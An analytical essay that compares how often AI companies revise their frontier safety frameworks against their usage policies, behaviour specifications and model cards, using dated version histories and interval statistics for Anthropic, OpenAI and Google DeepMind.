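# How often long-horizon AI safety commitments are revised compared with near-term operational policies

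## The documents compared and what counts as a revision

AI developers and governments publish documents that set out how they will limit harm from AI systems. Some of the promises are long-horizon commitments, which either concern models or conditions that do not exist yet or fall due a year or more ahead. Operational rules apply to current models and users and take effect at once or within weeks. People often assume that the long-horizon commitments stay the same while the operational rules keep changing. Checking this requires dated versions of the documents and a definition of which changes count as revisions.

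Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the first company policy on severe AI risks into effect in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and the risks they pose. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a policy.

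### Five kinds of document

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from a developer's most capable models | The developer | The developer itself | The developer's leadership or board |
| Usage policy: rules on what customers may and may not do with the models | The developer | Customers | The developer |
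| Behaviour specification: a description of how the models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude | The developer | The staff who train the models and, through training, the models | The developer |
| Model card or system card: a report on one model's tests, limits and safeguards | The developer, with the model | Nobody directly | The developer, by correcting it or issuing a card for the next model |
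| Government AI strategy: a state's plan for AI over several years | A government or ministry | At most the government's own agencies, until a law follows | The government in office, including a successor |

For every kind of document except the government strategy, the body that makes the commitment can rewrite it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has a fairly formal revision procedure. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

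Counting a change as a revision does not imply that Anthropic broke a promise. Anthropic (2023) said in the first edition of the RSP that its commitments would "evolve over time", and Anthropic (2026) called the RSP a voluntary framework when announcing the third edition. Holden Karnofsky, a policy researcher who now works at the company, likewise writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though readers easily got the impression that it had committed not to.

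### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Most safety frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Karnofsky described the general form in a primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and in a longer paper, Karnofsky (2024): if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment if they are not ready. For example, X might be the ability to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon, and Y might be filters that block such requests and security against theft of the model.

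The form is appealing because nobody has to forecast a date. The developer prepares for a danger without slowing down before the danger is real. But a promise without a date takes effect only when somebody decides that a model has reached X, which can be hard to decide.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research and development (R&D) that can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to do so, and automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling.

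Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring a year's gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of such progress happen in one, and the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

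### Horizon belongs to clauses

Classifying every safety framework as long-range and every usage policy as near-term would make the comparison misleading. Version 3.4 of the RSP, in effect since 8 July 2026, illustrates the problem.

An appendix to the policy contains a promise under the heading "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated R&D threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed to get one, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

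The same document also includes a current security control. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3 protections" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), which are safeguards it already applies to its models. They include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for weapons-related content, and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters.

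Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anyone can check whether it meets these deadlines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, was published under these requirements and includes a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report.

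Counting revisions by clause is better than counting them by document wherever the texts allow it. If Anthropic lengthened the reporting interval to nine months, for example, counting by document would treat this as a change to a long-range commitment, even though the promise about leading the field had not changed.

A clause about the future can also start to apply without being edited. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the automated R&D threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, the company said, with some uncertainty, that it believed this model had not crossed the threshold. Zinner found no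 separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page, and the wording of version 3.4 did not change.

Outsiders may date the crossing differently, so whether a clause is about the future can be disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner notes that METR calculated from figures in the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, where the threshold is 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards "not yet" for that date.

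### Age, revision rate and staleness

The age of a text is the time since it took effect. Its revision rate is the number of times its publisher changed it over a given period. A text is stale when its thresholds, methods or assumptions no longer match current models, regardless of its date. Age and revision rate can be calculated from a list of version dates, but judging staleness requires comparing the text with current models.

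Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons is sound, and old by the standards of the field. In version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, it covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.4, fourteen months later, has nearly the same wording but covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Models changed a great deal in that time. I think the wording lasted because it describes what a person could do with a model's help and doesn't name a test or score.

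Tests go out of date faster. When Anthropic stopped writing specific evaluations into the policy in October 2024, one reason it gave was that its most accurate tests changed too often.

In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic described the automated R&D threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and 37 days later, in April, Anthropic issued a clearer definition. That definition did not settle whether the threshold would be met if overall progress was steady or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. In July, after 97 days, Anthropic rewrote the definition to exclude such cases and conceded in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The April wording was arguably faulty from the start rather than outdated,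 but either way, a three-month-old text did not fit the situation it was meant for.

### Kinds of revision

A substantive revision changes what someone must do, as when version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports. A clarifying revision explains what the policy means without changing what anyone must do. For example, version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic may pause development even where the policy does not require it, which the company says was always true. A cosmetic revision fixes typos and formatting.

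A silent revision is a change of any size to a published document that the publisher neither announces nor logs. Anthropic has promised to record the differences between RSP versions in a change log, so a silent revision to the RSP would breach the policy. Where a publisher has made no such promise, the way to find a silent revision is to compare saved copies.

Publishers' own labels are a poor guide to whether a revision is substantive. Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision" in its log of policy updates. It amended only a footnote, but that footnote determined which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state; the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the risks in question did not warrant protection against either group.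 Even if that is right, the revision is substantive. For version 3.1, Anthropic wrote on its web page that neither of the main updates significantly changed the substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the R&D threshold. A workable test is whether a company could comply with one version while violating the other.

One version can also contain several kinds of revision. Version 3.4 has five numbered changes and some typographical corrections. In the numbered changes, Anthropic narrowed the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. It also committed to disclosing redactions, which it says its previous report already did.

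### Why counts of versions mislead

Publishers decide which changes get a version number and what goes into the numbered document. The complete rewrite of the RSP in February 2026 and the short set of changes about the Trust two months later each add one to the count. Anthropic now keeps its dated safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the participants in its bug bounties, had a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The RSP remained at version 3.4 after this change to the Roadmap.

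A larger change in conduct also did not lead to a new version number. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). When Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, the page still listed version 3.4 as current.

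Version 3.4 was then 147 days old and had not yet been replaced, so its interval was still open. Leaving that interval out of an average favours the short intervals that happen to be complete, while counting it as complete understates how long the text will stand. It is best reported as a minimum of 147 days.

The sample is also small. METR's December 2025 list of twelve frameworks gives version numbers only for those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has since added five more versions, so an average over all known intervals would largely describe one company. Anthropic's intervals are not independent either, since version 3.1 was written partly to fix the wording of version 3.0.

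Some commitments have not led to a published document. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, listed six signatories that had yet to publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Each of the six has zero revisions, the same count as a company whose framework needed no changes.

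### Two hypotheses

The common view contains two separate claims. The first is that long-horizon commitments become outdated because models advance while the thresholds and promises about them stay as first written. Evidence for this would have to include clauses that no longer fit current models but that their publishers have left in place. Long intervals between revisions would not be enough, as the weapons threshold shows. Frequent revision would not disprove the claim either, because a company can amend a framework every month and still leave its central threshold unusable.

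The second claim is that operational rules churn, meaning that publishers revise them often without making them fit the models they govern any better. A high revision rate alone does not show churn. On 8 December 2026, for example, Anthropic banned the use of Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, effective the same day. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, Anthropic attributed the change to the growing mathematical abilities of advanced models. Even monthly changes to a usage policy would not be churn if they were made for reasons like that.

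## Version histories of company safety frameworks

AI developers put most of their promises about future models in their safety frameworks, so frequent new versions would suggest that those promises are changing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks for long enough to check how often they are revised. Together, the three companies had issued at least twelve revisions by 6 December 2026, eight of them by Anthropic.

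### The dates

| Framework | Version | Date | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 |
| Anthropic, RSP | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 |
| Anthropic, RSP | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 |
| Anthropic, RSP | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 |
| Anthropic, RSP | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 |
| Anthropic, RSP | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 |
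| Anthropic, RSP | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| Anthropic, RSP | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 |
| Anthropic, RSP | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | at least 151 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 December 2023 | 484 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 | at least 600, if still current |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 263 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 230 |
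| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 207 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | at least 233, if still current |

All three companies told readers to expect changes. OpenAI (2023) introduced its first framework as "a living document", Anthropic uses the same phrase for the RSP, and Google DeepMind promises to keep developing its framework as it identifies new risks. The two companies that use the phrase have kept versions in place for very different lengths of time. Anthropic has twice replaced a version after 27 days, while OpenAI's second version has probably been in place for 600 days.

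The last interval for each company is still open, and the three figures are not equally certain. Anthropic's is firm because the company still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Google DeepMind's figure of 233 days assumes that the company has published no newer version since late July 2026, when it listed version 3.1, then about 100 days old, as its latest.

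OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). As of 28 September, the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices for training runs (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). No post on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November announces a replacement for the Preparedness Framework.

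OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is the latest sign that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is still in force. It has chapters on "Tracked Categories" of capability and on tests for "High" and "Critical" levels, an arrangement OpenAI introduced in version 2 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI still applies these levels, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A new version could have kept the same categories and levels, so this doesn't prove that version 2 is still in force, but 600 days is the best available figure for how long it has lasted.

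### How the RSP's average depends on the definition

The RSP's eight completed intervals lasted 27, 27, 37, 43, 44, 167, 286 and 392 days, for a total of 1,023. The mean is 128 days and the median is 43.5. No version lasted close to the mean, since five lasted 44 days or less and the other three lasted 167 days or more.

Adding the open interval, 151 days so far, as a ninth value hardly changes the median. The median is then 44 days and will stay there however long version 3.4 lasts.

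These figures count every numbered version as a revision, which Anthropic does not always do. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic called it the third version of the policy, though it was the fifth text to take effect. On its policy page, Anthropic described versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 as minor. The results under four possible rules for counting revisions follow.

| What counts as a revision of the RSP | Revisions | Intervals in days | Mean | Median |
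|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every numbered version | 8 | 392, 167, 44, 286, 37, 27, 27, 43 | 128 | 43.5 |
| Every version except those Anthropic called minor | 5 | 392, 497, 64, 27, 43 | 205 | 64 |
| Full rewrites, taken as versions 2.0 and 3.0 | 2 | 392, 497 | 444.5 | 444.5 |
| The one version Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, 3.0 | 1 | 889 | 889 | 889 |

The median interval between revisions grows about tenfold between the first rule and the third, from six weeks to nearly fifteen months. The mean grows only about three and a half times, because the long early intervals already raise it under the first rule. Someone could therefore use the same dates to argue that Anthropic constantly rewrites its promises (every six weeks) or that it rarely does (every fifteen months).

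Nearly all the small versions count as substantive revisions, because a company could comply with one version while violating the next. Anthropic's version 2.1, for example, added a capability threshold for weapons development by state programmes, though the company called it minor. Typographical corrections therefore don't explain the 43.5-day figure.

The revisions differ greatly in size. For version 2.0, Anthropic described eleven groups of changes, from the meaning of its safety levels to the timing of tests, while version 3.2 made three changes, all about the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two large revisions, versions 2.0 and 3.0, also differ from each other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls version 3.0 "substantially updated" and traces several elements of the first edition through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. A strict reader could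 therefore say that Anthropic kept one policy for 889 days, amended it three times, and then replaced it.

The pace of revision also changed. Anthropic made four revisions in the first 889 days, the last of them version 3.0, then four more in the next 134 days and none in the 151 days since. An average over the full history therefore combines at least two different rates.

Someone who consults the policy would notice much less change than someone who follows each release, because a random day is more likely to fall within a long-lived version. A reader who opened the RSP on a random day between September 2023 and July 2026 would, on average, have found a version that stood for 264 days. This average, which weights each interval by its own length, is about six times the median of the same eight intervals.

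None of these rules separates promises about the future from rules for the present. Revisions to the automated R&D threshold can be counted as changes to a long-horizon commitment, since Anthropic wrote it for future models. Anthropic introduced it in version 2.0 and changed it in versions 2.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, which is four of the seven versions after 2.0. The intervals between these changes, starting from version 2.0, are 167, 330, 37 and 97 days, with a mean of 158 and a median of 132. This is direct evidence against the belief that companies leave long-range clauses as first written while adjusting the practical rules around them, though it concerns the clause that Anthropic found hardest to define.

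### The three companies compared

Google DeepMind's three completed intervals between versions have become steadily shorter, at 263, 230 and 207 days. If version 3.1 is still in force, it has already lasted longer than the previous two versions, which would end the trend. Google DeepMind's intervals vary much less than Anthropic's. Its longest and shortest differ by 56 days, compared with a year for Anthropic. OpenAI has only one completed interval, of 484 days, so the regularity of its revisions can't be measured.

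Dividing the framework's whole age by the number of revisions is a simple way to correct for the open intervals. If a company revised at a steady rate, this would be the standard estimate of the time between revisions.

| Company | Revisions | Mean completed interval | Open interval to 6 December 2026 | Framework's age per revision | Mean interval between whole-number versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
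| Anthropic | 8 | 128 days | 151 days | 147 days | 444.5 days |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 233 days | 233 days | 311 days | 246.5 days |
| OpenAI | 1 | 484 days | 600 days | 1,084 days | 484 days |

The correction barely changes Anthropic's figure but more than doubles OpenAI's, to 1,084 days. That estimate is very imprecise because it rests on a single revision, and it would fall to 542 days on the day OpenAI published a new version. The ranking of the companies is more reliable than the figures. From 17 May 2024, when all three had a framework, to 6 December 2026, Anthropic made eight revisions, Google DeepMind three and OpenAI one.

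Counting only whole-number versions partly reverses that order. Google DeepMind then has the shortest average interval, and Anthropic's is within 40 days of OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore differs from the other two mainly in its small revisions. It issues a numbered version when it adjusts a definition or gives the Trust a new power. The others may save such changes for the next large version or may make fewer of them, and the dates are not enough to tell which.

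The three companies made one revision in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026. Without Anthropic, the counts are none, three and one, so a claim that the industry is revising its safety frameworks more and more often would also depend on a single company, and on about four and a half months of its record.

### The other Seoul signatories

Other companies have a much shorter record of revisions. In March 2025, METR's index of frameworks listed twelve companies with published texts and showed a "last updated" label for only two, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI became the third in April. The remaining nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI, whose framework was then still marked as a draft.

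The missing labels are weak evidence of how often these nine companies revise their frameworks. A framework written to fulfil the promise made in Seoul in May 2024 was at most ten months old in March 2025. Anthropic kept its first version for almost thirteen months and OpenAI for almost sixteen, so neither had revised its framework by that age either.

At least three of the twelve companies have revised a framework. It is not known how many of the other nine have done so, or when. Missing version numbers in METR's December 2025 list do not show that the first editions are still in use, because a company can replace a text without numbering it.

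### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and left the Preparedness Framework in place. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new framework applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that the company must publish under California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It is also the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments tied to the EU's AI Act.

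OpenAI keeps two documents because the law and its own policy use different terms. The legal framework covers models that meet statutory definitions, some of which depend on how much computing power is used. The risks it addresses include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI wants the Preparedness Framework to reflect its evolving practice and go beyond legal requirements, so it reserves the right to define catastrophic risk differently there.

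The separation probably also helps the company because a voluntary document is easier to change when California law does not oblige the company to follow it. Anthropic makes the same separation. It says in the RSP that it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy, to keep the RSP focused on the risks it considers most important.

The revision count depends on whether the new document is treated as a separate framework or as a revision of OpenAI's framework as a whole. If it is separate, the Preparedness Framework has been unchanged for 600 days and the Governance Framework has an open interval of 192 days. If it is a revision, OpenAI has completed two intervals, of 484 and 408 days, and the open interval is 192 days. The first reading follows OpenAI's own description, but the second is more useful to readers who want to know when the company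 last changed its published account of how it manages severe risk.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows why it matters which documents are tracked. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of the Preparedness Framework and said it would handle them by other means, including its behaviour specification, the Model Spec. Thirteen months later, the Governance Framework listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four categories of systemic risk and described OpenAI's approach to it as still exploratory. Someone following only the Preparedness Framework would record the removal but miss the topic's return in the other document.

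In future, one decision could also be counted as two revisions. OpenAI has committed to keeping the Governance Framework up to date with its policies and procedures, so a new version of the Preparedness Framework may well require an edit to the Governance Framework too. And because the Governance Framework is only a summary for EU purposes, OpenAI could change the fuller framework behind it without any visible change.

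Automated monitoring can overstate how often a framework is revised. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded an update to OpenAI's Governance Framework on 11 August 2026. The only change was to a related-article link, which now promoted a newer post about cybersecurity. The service rated the change as low in severity, but a count of its records would still include it.

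Anthropic's policy page causes a similar difficulty because the company also uses it for announcements other than new versions. On 10 February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a research threshold, and on 24 March it posted a revised procedure for reporting violations of the RSP, which employees had received in February. A change can thus take effect weeks before outsiders learn of it, which is another reason to measure intervals between effective dates where companies supply them.

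### Who must approve a change

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has a clearly documented board vote on changes. Its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a new RSP, but the Trust cannot veto it.

Some decisions that affect what the RSP requires do not need a vote on its text. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. Anthropic must provide its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains its dated goals, to the board and the Trust, but the RSP does not require either to approve changes to it. Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot meet that goal.

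The more detail a policy contains, the more often the board must act. The board approved specific tests in advance until Anthropic took them out of the RSP in version 2.0. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had replaced the tasks named in the policy for measuring autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. Some changes that might once have needed a new version of the RSP no longer do, so even the high count for Anthropic leaves them out.

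OpenAI has a looser procedure for the Governance Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group (a committee of internal safety leaders), several named officers or its executive leadership may propose an update. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly give either body a veto.

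OpenAI must publish a log of material changes within 30 days of making them, while Anthropic must publish a new RSP by the day it takes effect. RSP versions 3.1 and 3.2 were each in effect for less than 30 days. If OpenAI revised as quickly as Anthropic did that spring, it could replace a version before it had to log the previous changes.

OpenAI says that under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards and the company's leadership decides. Changes to the framework itself presumably follow a similar route. Google DeepMind does not name an approver on the page where it lists versions of its framework.

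Anthropic has the most formal revision procedure of the three companies but revises its framework most often. Its rules require board approval, so the board must have approved five versions between late February and early July 2026. Three companies are too few to show what effect board approval has, but Anthropic's record shows that requiring a board vote is not enough to prevent frequent revision.

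## Version histories of usage policies, model behaviour rules and model cards

OpenAI revises its usage policies more often than its safety framework, but Anthropic and Google do the reverse, so operational rules do not always change faster than promises about the future. All three companies now typically go about a year or longer between full versions of their usage policies. OpenAI changes its behaviour specification more often than that, and companies change the models, prompts and filters that customers use more often still.

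### Usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) includes a change log with fourteen entries. Nine are from 2021 and 2022 and are 78 days apart on average. For most of that time, developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications, and the company logged changes as small as a clarification that it did not allow Tweet generators. In February 2023, OpenAI merged its rules on content and on types of application into one policy. Since then, it has replaced each version after an average of 344 days.

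Anthropic updates its usage policy for Claude every year, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), though the last two full versions each took longer than a year. The earliest version with a firm date is the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on 15 September 2023. It was probably not the first, because Anthropic numbered it version 1.4 in a copy that Thomson Reuters published as an exhibit.

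Google has the fewest versions. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) dates from 14 March 2023. The replacement, *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dates from 17 December 2024 and was still current in mid-August 2026.

| Usage policy | In effect from | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 February 2023 | 329 |
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | 385 |
| OpenAI | 29 January 2025 | 273 |
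| OpenAI | 29 October 2025 | 387 |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | at least 16 |
| Anthropic | 15 September 2023 | 265 |
| Anthropic | 6 June 2024 | 466 |
| Anthropic | 15 September 2025 | 423 |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 8 December 2026 | just begun |
| Google | 14 March 2023 | 644 |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | at least 719, if still current |

OpenAI's log gives a separate effective date only for the newest entry, so the earlier OpenAI dates are the dates of the log entries. The last Anthropic date is when Anthropic banned using Claude to find new ways of breaking cryptography, a change to only one rule. Without that date, Anthropic's three intervals have a mean of 385 days.

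A list of effective dates misses at least one change to Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024). Two archived copies have the same effective date, 6 June 2024, but only one includes a paragraph allowing Anthropic to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The current policy also includes that paragraph, so Anthropic probably added it after June 2024 and kept the old date. The addition is substantive because it lets Anthropic sign contracts that permit what the general rules forbid. It looks like a silent revision, although Anthropic may have announced the exception elsewhere.

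### Usage policies compared with safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each revised their usage policies three times from 17 May 2024 to 6 December 2026, and Google revised its policy once. That is seven revisions in total, compared with twelve for the safety frameworks over the same period. Only OpenAI revised its usage policy more often than its framework.

Usage policies therefore changed less often than safety frameworks, contrary to the common view. The gap comes from Anthropic, because the other two companies together made four revisions to their usage policies and four to their safety frameworks. Counting the undated paragraph on government contracts and the December ban on cryptanalysis would raise Anthropic's usage-policy revisions to five, still fewer than the eight revisions of its RSP.

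One likely reason is that a usage policy binds customers, who need time to adapt. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gave 31 days' notice of the 2025 version, and the company gave 35 days' notice of the 2026 version. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its latest changes. A company that has to warn every customer has a reason to group small changes into one release. The RSP binds only Anthropic, so it needs no such notice. The immediate ban on cryptanalysis shows that the company will skip the notice period for a usage policy when it considers a rule urgent.

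Anthropic wrote that most of the November 2026 changes clarify existing rules. It also stressed that the changes mostly reflect what it already enforced, according to Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026). Cornelißen points out that customers and legal departments can now hold a product team to written rules that used to be implicit.

Some of the changes go beyond clarification. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and took journalism off its list of high-risk uses. A political campaign could comply with the new version while violating the old one.

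Google's 2024 rewrite may not have changed the substance of its policy. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google wrote that it was introducing no new policies and not changing how it enforced them. If that is right, the requirements for users of its AI tools stayed the same from March 2023 until at least August 2026. General bans on fraud or on tracking people without consent can last that long without becoming outdated. But the policy has no specific rules for machinery that a model controls, while Anthropic added such rules in November 2026.

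Google may cover such uses in other documents. It has a separate acceptable use policy for its cloud customers, and it has since replaced the version dated 13 October 2025 (Google, 2025). Someone who followed only the generative AI policy would miss these changes, although the cloud policy covers much more than AI.

### Behaviour specifications

OpenAI revises its Model Spec more often than its usage policy. Blockchain News dates the first version of the Model Spec to 8 May 2024, and OpenAI dates the second to 12 February 2025 in its public repository. The third followed on 11 April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the dates of the next four.

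| Model Spec version | Days until the next version |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | 280 |
| 12 February 2025 | 58 |
| 11 April 2025 | 154 |
| 12 September 2025 | 45 |
| 27 October 2025 | 52 |
| 18 December 2025 | 243 |
| 18 August 2026 | at least 110, if still current |

The six completed intervals have a mean of 139 days and a median of 106. The table could be missing a version, because OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for each update.

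Anthropic has been much slower to revise the equivalent document. It published a list of principles for Claude, which it called a constitution, in May 2023 and replaced it with a far longer text in January 2026, about 32 months later.

| Revisions from 17 May 2024 to 6 December 2026 | Safety framework | Usage policy | Behaviour specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | at least 6 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 3 | at least 1 |

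OpenAI's row fits the common view, since the company has revised its rules for present models most and its framework for future dangers least. Anthropic's row shows the opposite order. For these two companies, the kind of document does not predict how often it changes, though two companies are a small basis for a general rule. Each company seems to edit one document continually and replace the others occasionally.

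The Model Spec's revisions look substantive. OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions for users. In October it extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and in December it added principles for users under 18. Each of these revisions dealt with a use of the models that the previous version had covered less fully.

Frequent revision did not keep the whole text current, however. In August 2026, after five earlier revisions of the document, OpenAI removed what it called "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", meaning models that do not work through a problem before answering. A near-term rule can therefore go out of date just as a long-range one can, even when its publisher revises the document every few months.

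### Faster changes in models, settings and enforcement

OpenAI posted fourteen other entries in its release notes between the December 2025 and August 2026 versions of the Model Spec, covering new models, updates to existing ones, retirements and changes to settings. Several of these changes affected what users experienced while the published behaviour rules stayed the same.

On 10 January 2026, for example, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings, because users preferred faster answers. The same day, it accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. On 22 January, it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. It updated that model again on 10 February to make its tone more measured.

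OpenAI can also reverse a change within days. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini, deployed less than a week earlier to give longer answers, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. This withdrawal and the correction to the Extended setting come closest to churn in these records, because each restored an earlier state, although the withdrawal was a response to a possible safety problem.

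In principle, OpenAI writes a rule in the Model Spec and then trains its models to follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" and say that OpenAI continually brings its systems into closer alignment with it. Sometimes OpenAI releases the changed model before it publishes the rule. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant to better recognise and support people in distress, and 24 days later it published the expanded guidance on mental health, though it may have drafted that guidance before it trained the model.

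AI developers can also enforce restrictions before writing them into their usage policies. On 9 January 2026 Anthropic began blocking third-party tools that posed as its coding client, Claude Code, according to AI Hackers. In April it restricted how subscribers could use Claude through tools such as OpenClaw, according to Guavy's *Anthropic Restricts Third-Party Access to Claude AI Platform*. These sources are weak, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect in November, covers the same conduct. It now prohibits reselling or proxying access to Claude by unauthorised means, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent the client in use.

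The 2024 version had no such clause. If Anthropic first wrote the rule into its usage policy in November 2026, it did so about ten months after the first block. The delay may be shorter, since the company could have relied on its terms of service or on wording in the 2025 version. OpenAI made a similar change eight days after Anthropic. Since 20 November, anyone who runs a service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's approval.

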